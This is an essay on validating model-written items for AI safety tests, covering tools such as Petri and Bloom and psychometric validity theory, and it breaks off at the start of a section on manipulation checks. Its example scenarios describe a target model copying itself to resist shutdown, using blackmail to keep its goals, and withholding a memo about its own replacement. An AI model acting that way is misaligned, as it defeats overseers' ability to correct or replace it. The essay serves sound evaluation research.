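# Validating machine-generated test items when AI models check other AI models

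## How models came to write, check and grade tests of other models

Developers test language models for ability, for example with mathematics problems. They also test for conduct such as flattery, deception, resistance to shutdown, or taking more access than a task needs. Testers can't directly observe a model's tendency toward such conduct, so they have to put the model in a situation, record what it does and infer the tendency from the record. Psychologists, who have the same difficulty with people, call an unobservable property like this a construct and each question or scenario in the test an item.

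Until 2022, people wrote nearly all the items in tests of language models. Language models now write many of them, decide which ones are good enough to use, and grade the answers. This makes it harder to show that an item measures what its designers intended, because the model that checks an item may overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote it.

A machine-made test involves four roles. A generator writes the items, a validator decides whether each item is fit for use, the target is the model under test, and a judge scores the target's response. People can fill any role except the target's, and often still fill some of them. One model can also fill several roles.

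In a test of self-preservation, for example, the generator receives a description of the behaviour and writes a scenario. The target runs the nightly backups for a small firm, and its queue contains a notice that an engineer will switch it off at midnight. The validator checks whether the text is coherent, whether shutdown is at stake, and whether the target has any means of resisting. If the item passes, the target receives it as though it were ordinary work. It may finish the backups and stop, or it may copy itself to another server. The judge reads the record and scores it, say from 1 to 10. After a few hundred such items, the tester reports the share of high scores as the target's rate of self-preservation. If the generator did not give the target access to a second server and the validator missed the omission, the rate will be low regardless of the target's tendencies.

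### The first model-written tests

The practice took hold with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. They produced 154 datasets. To test personality and opinion, they prompted a language model to write statements that a person with a given trait would make and statements that the person would reject. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) quote some of the statements for agreeableness, including one an agreeable person would make, about the importance of kindness and respect, and one they would reject, about enjoying confrontations.

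A second model then estimated how likely each statement's label was to be right, and the team kept the statements with the highest estimates. The target model was asked whether it would say each statement and had only to answer yes or no. A few lines of code could count the yes answers, so no model was needed as a judge.

Crowd workers hired online checked samples of the finished items, judging how relevant each was to the trait and whether its label was correct. They found the items highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels, depending on the dataset, sometimes more than for comparable data written by people. This is good evidence that human readers understood the items as the team intended, but much weaker evidence about what a target's "yes" means. Perez and colleagues drew some striking conclusions from the targets' answers, including that training on human preferences can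 strengthen a model's stated desire to avoid shutdown.

Other researchers also used the labels. Miehling and colleagues measured how far a prompt can shift a model's persona, and they weighted each answer by 2(*c* − 0.5), where *c* is the validator model's confidence in the statement's label. An answer counts in full when *c* = 1 and not at all when *c* = 0.5, so the target's score depends partly on the validator's confidence.

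Models were attractive as test writers mainly because they were fast. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that a model can generate a set of questions in minutes, while people take days or months. The company still relied on people to verify the items, and warned that a generator's social biases and fabrications could pass into the test and skew results "in hard-to-disentangle ways".

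Dev and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, re-examined part of the 2022 data and found substantial problems. This part contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on advanced AI risk, in 16 categories such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of the questions and models wrote the rest. Both sets covered the same categories, so they should have produced similar results for any given model being tested. However, the rate at which the tested model chose the answer displaying the behaviour differed between the sets by an average of 14 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 23 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. In the power-seeking category, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer in 25% of the human-written questions and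 88% of the model-written ones.

Clerical errors may explain some of this. The model-written questions contained stray tags, missing answer choices and, in a few cases, hints such as "PICK THIS" beside an answer. Dev and colleagues also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted. An inverted key turns 12% into 88%, so if the figure for Haiku comes from the uncorrected key, the real gap on power-seeking is 13 points, not 63.

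Subject matter probably explains much of the rest. On the power-seeking questions, a simple classifier using numerical summaries of meaning could tell the human-written and model-written sets apart with 99% accuracy. When Dev and colleagues regenerated the questions with a newer model, the gap in responses shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only once they had also steered the generator towards the topics that the human writers had chosen. The human-written questions were not necessarily better. A grader model, GPT-4o mini, gave them a mean quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. Given the hints and the inverted keys, that result casts doubt on the grader's scores as well as on the quality of the human-written questions.

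### Models as validators

Dev and colleagues proposed a remedy that gave most of the validator's job to a model. They generated new questions and discarded any that GPT-4o mini scored below 7. They chose this grader because it came from a different model family than the generator, and earlier research had found that models tend to favour their own output. The mean quality score rose from 8.1 to 8.5, but discarding the lowest-scoring questions necessarily raises the mean. They also ran a check that seems more informative, in which they instructed a model to answer each question in the most power-seeking way it could, and then in the least. If the answer stays the same under both instructions, the question is probably too confused, or too likely to trigger a refusal, to reveal a tendency.

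Filtering by models can bring test labels closer to human judgment. *PADMÉ* (2026), which presents a method for making test data for models that grade AI agents, compares machine-made labels with the majority vote of three human annotators on 150 preference pairs. The labels matched the human vote on 73.3% of the pairs before any filtering. After one model removed 36 pairs it disputed, the labels matched on 84.2% of the remaining pairs. A second model removed ten more, which raised the figure only to 84.6%.

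*Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that chooses among labelled options, uses Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B both to write test inputs and to check them. Qwen writes ten inputs for each label. A second call to Qwen receives the inputs without their labels and chooses a label for each, and the pipeline drops any input whose two labels differ. This removes inputs that confuse Qwen, along with some that are merely hard. The paper acknowledges that the filter "cannot remove errors the teacher [Qwen] makes consistently", and that the finished test therefore measures agreement with Qwen.

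### From questions to scenarios

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questions about what a model would do, such as multiple-choice questions about power, are poorly suited to the systems now in use. The usual tests prompt a bare language model to describe its values or its behaviour in hypothetical situations, while an agent works through tools and has real opportunities to act. A test of an agent should presumably give it something to do. But a scenario with files, emails and working tools takes far longer to build than a question, and automation has gone furthest in building such scenarios.

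In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for discovering model behaviour that nobody had thought to count. A researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary language, such as one to test whether the target model will use blackmail to preserve its goals. A model called the auditor then invents the setting, plays the users and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcripts on several dimensions so that people can read the most worrying ones first. The pilot used 111 instructions on 14 models.

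Bloom, which Anthropic released that December, does the counting. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe it, the researcher starts from a behaviour that is already of interest, and the tool generates many scenarios around that behaviour to find out how often it occurs. The work runs in four stages:

1. Understanding. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what the test is meant to measure and how the behaviour comes about.
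2. Ideation. The model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), the environment, and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout. A model plays each scenario out with the target, simulating the user and the tool results as it goes, until the target shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
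4. Judgment. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and scores secondary qualities such as realism. A further model writes a report on the whole set.

The headline figure is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. For self-preservation, Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom a transcript of a model committing blackmail as its example, and had it generate five-turn scenarios in which the target could resist shutdown or replacement. They ran three sets of 100 on each of 16 models. This benchmark and three others took them a few days in all. Claude Opus 4.1 did the work at every stage, so one model invented the situations, acted them out and graded the results, for targets that included other Claude models. (Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with human ones, and found that the choice of generator affects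 the results.)

Bloom has no separate stage for a validator. The researcher reads some sample scenarios while setting up the test, and after the run can use the judge's scores for realism and validity to drop poor transcripts. The current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, lets the user choose different models to write the scenarios, run them and judge them. It saves the scenarios as text files that a person can edit or delete, but the standard command produces the finished scenarios without pausing for anyone to read them.

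Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. With the third version, Petri incorporated Bloom, and Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit.

### Measuring a tendency and manipulating a cause

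A Bloom suite measures a tendency as a rate, such as the share of shutdown scenarios in which the target resists. Researchers often also want to know why the target resists, which they can't tell from the rate. To find out, they usually write two versions of an item that differ in one planned respect, called the manipulation, and compare how the target behaves in each.

After Petri tests showed models reporting wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for, Anthropic reran the scenario with one factor removed at a time. Removing the target's permission to act on its own brought the whistleblowing score to or near its lowest level in all seven models tested. Removing the complicity of the company's leaders also lowered scores, but by smaller and more varied amounts. Some models tried to report explicitly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic took this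 as a sign, absent from the original whistleblowing rate, that the models may be following a familiar story pattern more than a steady aim of preventing harm.

Getting a generator to produce items with an exact structure is hard. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wanted scenarios that match simple games from economics, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They requested 400 prisoner's dilemmas from a version of GPT-3, and only 34% passed the crowd workers' check. The scenarios that crowd workers wrote themselves needed heavy editing. Checking was about as hard as writing. The false positive rate, which is the share of faulty scenarios that a checker accepts, reached 0.85 for the prisoner's dilemma.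 GPT-3 is a very old model, and current generators surely do better. But a threat to a model's goals, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, has no precise definition against which anyone can check a scenario.

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) gave the generating model a smaller role. They objected that the items of Perez and colleagues were hard to interpret because nothing structured how the model wrote them. They wanted to test whether a model can work out what other people believe. They drew up a template of causes and effects, GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence, and the team assembled the sentences into stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. One version says that Noor sees the swap and the other that she doesn't, while the background stays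 the same word for word. In a control story, the swap is replaced by an event that doesn't affect the milk, such as a musician starting to play. Each of 200 filled templates yielded 25 conditions, for a total of 5,000 items. Two team members read 100 of the templates, agreed about 94% of the time on whether the story followed its assigned structure, and gave the items an average of more than 4.3 out of 5 for testing the intended behaviour.

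Bloom offers much less control. Gupta and colleagues warn that it can't guarantee precision where a test depends on "changing exactly one word between test cases". In the version that Meridian Labs maintains, a model can rewrite a base scenario along one axis, such as emotional pressure. The model is supposed to leave everything else intact, but someone has to check that it did.

An implausible detail in both versions of an item can distort the measured rate of a behaviour while leaving the difference between the versions roughly right. If the detail is in only one version, it can produce a difference even when the manipulation had no effect.

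### A memo about a replacement

In an invented experiment, the target works as an office email assistant and has to forward a memo to the staff. Version A of the memo says that the office will replace the assistant on Friday, and version B says that it will replace an unrelated program that day. The manipulation is meant to change one construct, the threat of replacement. A model writes 200 such pairs, with different offices and wording, and a second model reads and approves them. The target then handles all 400 memos. A third model, acting as judge, finds that the target withheld the memo in 24% of the A versions and 12% of the B versions.

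That makes 48 memos against 24. If the two versions had the same effect and the items were independent, a gap this wide would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in 500, so chance is not the main worry. The obvious reading is that the target sometimes acts to protect itself, and a developer who believed this might well delay a release.

The threat of replacement is the obvious explanation for why the judge recorded twice as much withholding in version A, but accepting it means relying on the judgments of two models. The second model's approval is the only evidence so far that the versions don't differ in any other way that matters, and the third model's verdict is the only evidence that the target withheld those memos.

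## What it means for a test item to measure a construct

The tester in the memo experiment wants to treat a withheld memo as a sign of self-preservation. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies inferring an unobservable construct from a score. They call this the question of validity, and they still disagree about what "validity" means.

The disagreement matters in practice when all the evidence comes from one source. Suppose a generator writes two sets of 100 shutdown scenarios from the same description of self-preservation. A tester runs both sets on 20 models, and a single judge scores the transcripts. The models that resist shutdown most often in the first set also tend to do so in the second, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two rates (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The figures are imaginary, but tools like Bloom make this kind of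 check easy to run. How strongly the correlation supports the test's validity depends on which account of validity the tester adopts.

### A network of predictions

Some tests need no theory of what they measure. An employer who selects workers with a block-moving test only wants to predict how well they will do the job, and can compare the scores with their later performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the harder case, in which no available measure is good enough to check the test against. For example, a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity may be no more accurate than the test it is supposed to check. Self-preservation in language models presents the same problem, since nobody has a trusted list of which models have it.

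According to Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to observable behaviour and to other constructs. They called this system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. To validate a test, a researcher uses the network to predict how the scores should relate to other measurements, and then takes those measurements.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, rather than only that it predicts sweating, has to address rival explanations such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the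 student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although a measure of ambition should correlate with them. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation, though no single one would have been enough.

On this account, the correlation of 0.70 between the two sets of shutdown scenarios is some evidence that they measure self-preservation. If self-preservation is a stable tendency, a model that has it should show it in both sets, and that prediction came true. But Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour, because a rival explanation is unlikely to fit them all. These two sets are very similar, since both consist of shutdown scenarios from the same generator. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that "High internal consistency may lower validity",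 since items can agree because they share a flaw. In one test of interpreting data, for example, scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question.

A failed prediction would also have been hard to interpret. If the correlation had been 0.05, the scenarios might have been poor, the experiment might have gone wrong, or the theory might have been mistaken. A mistaken theory is a serious possibility for language models, which may have no general tendency to preserve themselves and may simply respond differently to different situations.

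Cronbach and Meehl describe a check, now usually called a known-groups test, that is easy to apply to AI models. Two psychologists had tested a scale of attitudes to the church by comparing the scores of churchgoers and non-churchgoers. Churchgoing is not the same as the attitude, but similar scores would have cast serious doubt on the scale. A tester could likewise train a copy of a model to resist shutdown and check whether the test scenarios distinguish it from the original. Passing would be weaker evidence for the scenarios than failing would be against them, because the training might also change how the copy responds to fiction or to instructions.

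### Agreement between different methods

According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the nomological network was useful in theory but came without a method, and Campbell and Fiske (1959) wrote *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* partly to supply one. They observed that every test combines a trait with a method. Scores on an honesty questionnaire may reflect honesty, but they also reflect how people answer questionnaires. Two tests can therefore correlate because they share either a trait or a method.

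Campbell and Fiske distinguished reliability from validity by how similar the methods are. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is shown by agreement when the methods are as different as possible. They treated the two as regions on a continuum because methods can be more or less independent. The two sets of shutdown scenarios share a description, a generator and a judge, so the 0.70 falls at the reliability end. It indicates that the pipeline gives consistent results but provides very little evidence of what the pipeline measures.

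A researcher needs to measure at least two traits by at least two methods to separate the effects of trait and method. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from 1934 on schoolchildren. The children's classmates had rated them on several traits, and the children had also taken a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The table gives the correlations for two of the traits, with reliabilities in parentheses.

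| | Honesty, classmates | School drive, classmates | Honesty, word test | School drive, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, classmates | (0.80) | | | |
| School drive, classmates | 0.78 | (0.89) | | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.12 | 0.08 | (0.38) | |
| School drive, word test | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | (0.36) |

The most basic requirement is convergent evidence, meaning that two methods of measuring the same trait should agree. They barely do here, with correlations of 0.12 for honesty and 0.16 for school drive. The remaining requirements concern discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure of one trait does not also measure others. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Honesty fails the first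 of these requirements, because classmates' ratings of honesty correlate slightly better with the word test's measure of school drive (0.15) than with its measure of honesty (0.12). Both traits fail the second badly, because classmates' ratings of honesty and school drive correlate at 0.78. Children seem to have formed one general opinion of a classmate and applied it to everything. Campbell and Fiske added that the pattern of correlations among traits should look the same for every method, which takes more than two traits to check.

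A tester could build the same table for self-preservation. The second trait might be flattery, and the second method might be human-written tasks that a program scores from the target's logged actions. If the generator's flattery scenarios correlate at 0.65 with its shutdown scenarios, then most of the original 0.70 can be explained without self-preservation. Perhaps some models go along with dramatic premises more readily than others, or the judge gives higher scores to longer replies. The two traits may also really be correlated, and the second method would help to settle that.

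Differences in general ability are another likely source of the correlation. Kearns (2025) found in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the "capabilities" researchers extract from correlations among benchmarks are often stand-ins for model size. If the 20 models differ greatly in size, almost any two tests on which larger models perform differently from smaller ones will correlate. Psychologists had a similar problem with a test of social intelligence in the 1930s. Campbell and Fiske report that three of its parts, covering memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with tests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. There was therefore no good reason to think the test measured a separate social ability.

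### Interpretations and chains of inference

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick built a broader theory on that idea. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he restated his 1989 definition, which applies validity to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. The same shutdown scenarios might support the claim that a model sometimes writes defiant text but not the claim that it would sabotage a real shutdown.

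Messick identified two main threats to an interpretation, both present to some degree in every test. Construct underrepresentation means that the test omits important parts of the construct. For example, scenarios in which the target can only argue with an engineer don't test whether it would copy files, disable monitoring or quietly delay the handover. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a task too hard, as when a history exam penalises slow readers, or too easy, as when the wording gives the answer away. Messick thought realistic simulations were especially prone to this because they contain so many contextual clues. A machine-written office scenario with a midnight shutdown notice contains many such clues.

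Messick also listed the kinds of evidence that a complete case should cover: the content of the items, the processes that produce the responses, the fit between the scoring rule and the structure of the construct, how far results generalise, relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the test. The 0.70 is part of the evidence on generalisation. Messick would still have required discriminant evidence against the rival explanations, and he thought that directly studying how people arrive at their answers might provide the most illuminating evidence.

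Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offered a more orderly way to build the case. The tester writes down each inference between the response and the final decision, along with its assumptions, and then judges whether the chain is complete and each link plausible. For the shutdown scenarios the chain would run roughly as follows:

- Scoring: the judge's 8 out of 10 reflects what the target did.
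- Generalisation: these 100 scenarios stand in for the many others that the tester could have used.
- Extrapolation: what the target does in the scenarios indicates what it would do in real work.
- Decision: a rate this high justifies delaying a release.

The correlation of 0.70 supports only the generalisation, and only to other scenarios that this generator would write from this description. It does not support the scoring, because one judge scored both sets, and a judge that makes the same mistake in both will raise the correlation. It is irrelevant to the other two links. Kane's approach makes such gaps easy to see, which is probably its greatest merit for anyone reviewing a safety test.

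It depends, though, on the tester remembering to write down the doubtful assumption. Messick's example was Kane's earlier analysis of a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane covered seven assumptions but did not ask whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others. An average over shutdown scenarios has the same problem. A model that sabotages its shutdown in one of 100 runs has a lower failure rate than a model that stalls in ten of them, though most people would worry more about the first.

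Some theorists object to including decisions and consequences in validity at all. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that support for what a score means and support for a particular use of it are incompatible concerns, and that combining them has held back both theory and practice. Separating them seems useful for safety tests. Even with better evidence that the scenarios measure self-preservation, a developer would still have to decide what rate is too high. A developer might also reasonably act on weak evidence when the possible harm is large.

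### Whether the property exists

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defended a much simpler view: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and moves the mercury, regardless of what anyone knows or believes about it. On this account, validity is a fact about the world, and correlations are at best evidence of it.

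The correlation of 0.70 suggests that some difference among the 20 models affects their scores on both sets. That difference could be in self-preservation, size or readiness to play along with a story, and the correlation would be the same in each case. Borsboom and colleagues wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". The scores may also not reflect a single attribute. If one model resists because it is continuing a familiar plot and another because it was instructed to finish the backups, their scores have different causes and don't place them on a common scale.

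The causal account requires that the attribute being tested produce the scores, which is a demanding standard for language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, rather than just behave like people who have it. Research on the inner workings of models might eventually answer this, but he judges that it has mainly explained narrow things, such as how a model represents Paris or performs addition. Still, the causal account clarifies what to doubt. The tester concludes that self-preservation produced the scores, and a correlation between two sets of scores can't establish that.

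### How benchmark designers have argued for validity

Whichever account the tester prefers, the next step is to collect evidence that doesn't come from the models that generated and judged the items. Designers of AI benchmarks have rarely done so. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, nearly all of them recent. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic articles, and 29 experts read the rest. The team checked the model's screening against human labels for 50 articles.

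About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Some evidence of construct validity was available for 53%, a comparison with other benchmarks for similar properties for 35%, and statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing results for 16%. Language models wrote at least some of the items in 31% of the benchmarks and scored at least some of the responses in 17%. These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

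Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight headings, which tells designers to define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models that were trained on the test, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the claim to validity. Under the heading on representative items, they advise designers to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated datasets. They also recommend checking machine-written items for material that may be in models' training data, and validating any model that extracts answers from responses. This advice is sound, but it doesn't specify who should verify the items, so a designer could follow it by calling the generator again to check its own items.

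Safety benchmarks have further weaknesses, mostly at the extrapolation step in Kane's chain. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks the designers had specified in advance, 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 34% stated which risks they left out. They also point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

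### Correlations among fifty-six benchmarks

Reviews of this kind record what designers wrote about their benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) analyzed the scores instead. They adapted Campbell and Fiske's matrix and ran 53 models from 31 model families on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities and 39 on safety. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models scored too much alike and four on which formatting distorted the results, leaving 48. They grouped these by what the designers said each one measured, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order.

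Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed with each other. But they agreed about as well with capability benchmarks that had a different label, so "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not be separate things as these tests measure them. Safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others that had the same label.

Predictions of individual answers gave similar results. Desai and colleagues compared a statistical model with a single trait underlying both benchmarks in a pair to a model with a separate trait for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For safety benchmarks with the same label, using separate traits improved the score by 0.032, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the safety benchmarks are bad. A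 word like "bias" may cover several properties that need not rise and fall together.

The result most relevant to the shutdown scenarios comes from Desai and colleagues, who estimated how far a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension or refusal. With three formats (multiple choice, free response that must match a set answer, and free response with a model as judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a model judge and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept effect disappeared. Because nobody assigned the formats at random, benchmarks that use a model judge may also resemble one another in subject matter. Even so, different teams built these benchmarks, whereas the two sets of shutdown scenarios share far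 more than a scoring format, so much of the 0.70 could easily come from the pipeline.

Desai and colleagues also examined single benchmarks. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. Asked which of them is strong, a model should reply that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). But a safety benchmark can pass a discriminant test, as OR-Bench did. It tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and its scores correlated much more strongly with other tests of that tendency than with any capability, by 0.52 to 0.62.

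The study covers only single-turn tasks, so it includes nothing like a Bloom scenario, and it doesn't control for the general ability that may explain many of the correlations. Its main practical value may be that the scores are public, so a designer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and cheaply find out which existing benchmarks it resembles.

### An audit of one refusal score

Correlations between whole benchmarks can't show whether a single benchmark measures one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined that question in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026). They started from Borsboom and colleagues' condition that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it. Their candidate attribute was harmful refusal, their term for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or prohibited requests, and they looked for it in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from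 Stanford.

Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure the construct. On three of them, the models passed 92 to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth was HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 usable items. Two judge models had each scored every response, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks.

The team used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that AI model *i* passes item *j* is σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)). Here *θ*ᵢ is the AI model's level on the trait, *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the item separates AI models, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If harmful refusal is the only trait behind the responses, one value of *θ* per AI model should predict them well. The team hid a fifth of the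 responses, fitted the statistical models to the rest, and measured the error on the hidden ones with log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more.

Using a single trait gave a prediction error of 0.470, or 0.322 in its best version. Using three traits, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, gave an error of 0.258. The copyright trait was the most distinct, probably because the outcome depends heavily on what a model memorised in training. With the copyright items removed, two traits still predicted better than one in all five random splits of the data, though by a smaller margin (0.278 against 0.293).

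Stewart and colleagues then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If the score measured one trait, models with the same level of that trait should pass any given item equally often, regardless of developer. The two developers' models differed on 13 items under the single score, but on only one when each type of request had its own score. The team warns that the separate scores may have hidden real differences between the developers. Models from the same company are also hardly independent. The main evidence against a single refusal score is the prediction errors, and it applies only to these models and judges.

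If one trait can't explain the responses, the tester should stop reading the score as a measure of one trait. Even if one trait does explain them, the audit can't show that it is the trait the test was meant to measure. The shutdown scenarios might well pass because the generator wrote the same kind of story 200 times, and the trait that explains the responses could be how a model reacts to that kind of story.

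### The missing theory

Freiesleben argues that AI researchers should follow Cronbach and Meehl and build a theoretical network, linking abilities to tasks and to one another, before they build a benchmark. He thinks the causal account assumes too much about what exists inside a model, while the approach of Messick and Kane gives too little guidance on what a word like "reasoning" means. For reasoning, he would start with an established theory of human abilities, which relates reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and to other abilities, such as working memory. Designers would write benchmarks for the tasks, combine the results into scores for the abilities, and check whether those scores relate to one another as the theory predicts.

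Freiesleben raises the objection that this is a theory of human minds. If a model scores high on reasoning and low on working memory, the benchmark may be faulty, or the theory may not apply to models. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because test design in AI is still immature. He also argues that starting from human psychology keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what users will take it to mean. AI researchers also have an advantage over psychologists because they can give the same model as many tests as they like.

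His defence is less convincing for self-preservation. Models do perform the tasks that human theories of reasoning describe, but human self-preservation involves pain, hunger and fear of death, and nobody knows which of these, if any, has a counterpart in a language model. Psychology is not an encouraging precedent either. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

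Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychology worked with crude, half-explicit laws, and thought that even a sketch of a network of such laws gave a construct some meaning. They didn't require a finished theory, but the tester had to state the sketch clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one of them that a test works and the other that it doesn't.

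"Self-preservation" has at least two such meanings. It may mean a tendency to keep running, in which case we would expect a model to resist shutdown even if its replacement has the same goals. Or it may mean a tendency to protect its goals, in which case we would expect the model to resist less when its replacement shares them, and also to resist when developers plan to retrain it without switching it off. Under either meaning, resistance should not depend much on whether the scenario concerns email or backups, or on whether a person or a model wrote it.

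Even this very small network makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The correlation of 0.70 fits both meanings equally well, and it also fits a model that merely recognises a familiar plot. To tell these explanations apart, the tester has to vary one feature of the scenario, such as the replacement's goals, and show that the change affected only what the target took to be at stake.

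## What psychologists require of an experimental manipulation

Experimental psychologists often have to show that a change in a situation altered one construct without altering others. A researcher who suspects that anxiety makes people seek company can't raise their anxiety directly. She can threaten them with electric shocks or show them a frightening film, but they may find the film silly or resent her for showing it.

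Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025), in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, distinguish an experiment's internal validity from its construct validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference in behaviour. Random assignment largely secures it, because in a large enough sample it spreads participants' other characteristics evenly across the groups. Construct validity concerns what the treatment changed in theoretical terms. A manipulation has construct validity if it changes the intended construct and, in their words, "that and only that".

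In the memo experiment, the target withheld 24% of the memos about its own replacement and 12% of the memos about another program's replacement. If the judge scored the records correctly and the two sets of memos were otherwise alike, the difference in wording caused the gap. But the wording may have had this effect by threatening the target, or by making the memo look like news that would upset the staff. The experiment could therefore be internally valid and still lead to a wrong conclusion about self-preservation.

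The validity of a manipulation is separate from the validity of a measure. On the causal account that Borsboom and colleagues defended, a test is valid if the construct affects the score. A manipulation has to change the construct. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a film meant to make people anxious may fail to do so even if the scale used to measure their anxiety is excellent.

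Giving everyone the same treatment doesn't guarantee the same state either. In an earlier experiment, Wilson and other researchers studied whether people left alone with their thoughts would choose to give themselves an electric shock. Everyone first received a sample shock. In pilot tests, women rated it as more painful than men did, so the researchers used a slightly lower voltage for women, which produced similar pain ratings.

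### Three kinds of manipulation check

The psychologist Leon Festinger warned in 1953 that it is "rarely safe to assume" in advance that a manipulation will succeed. Many experimenters now include a manipulation check, but they use that name for three different things.

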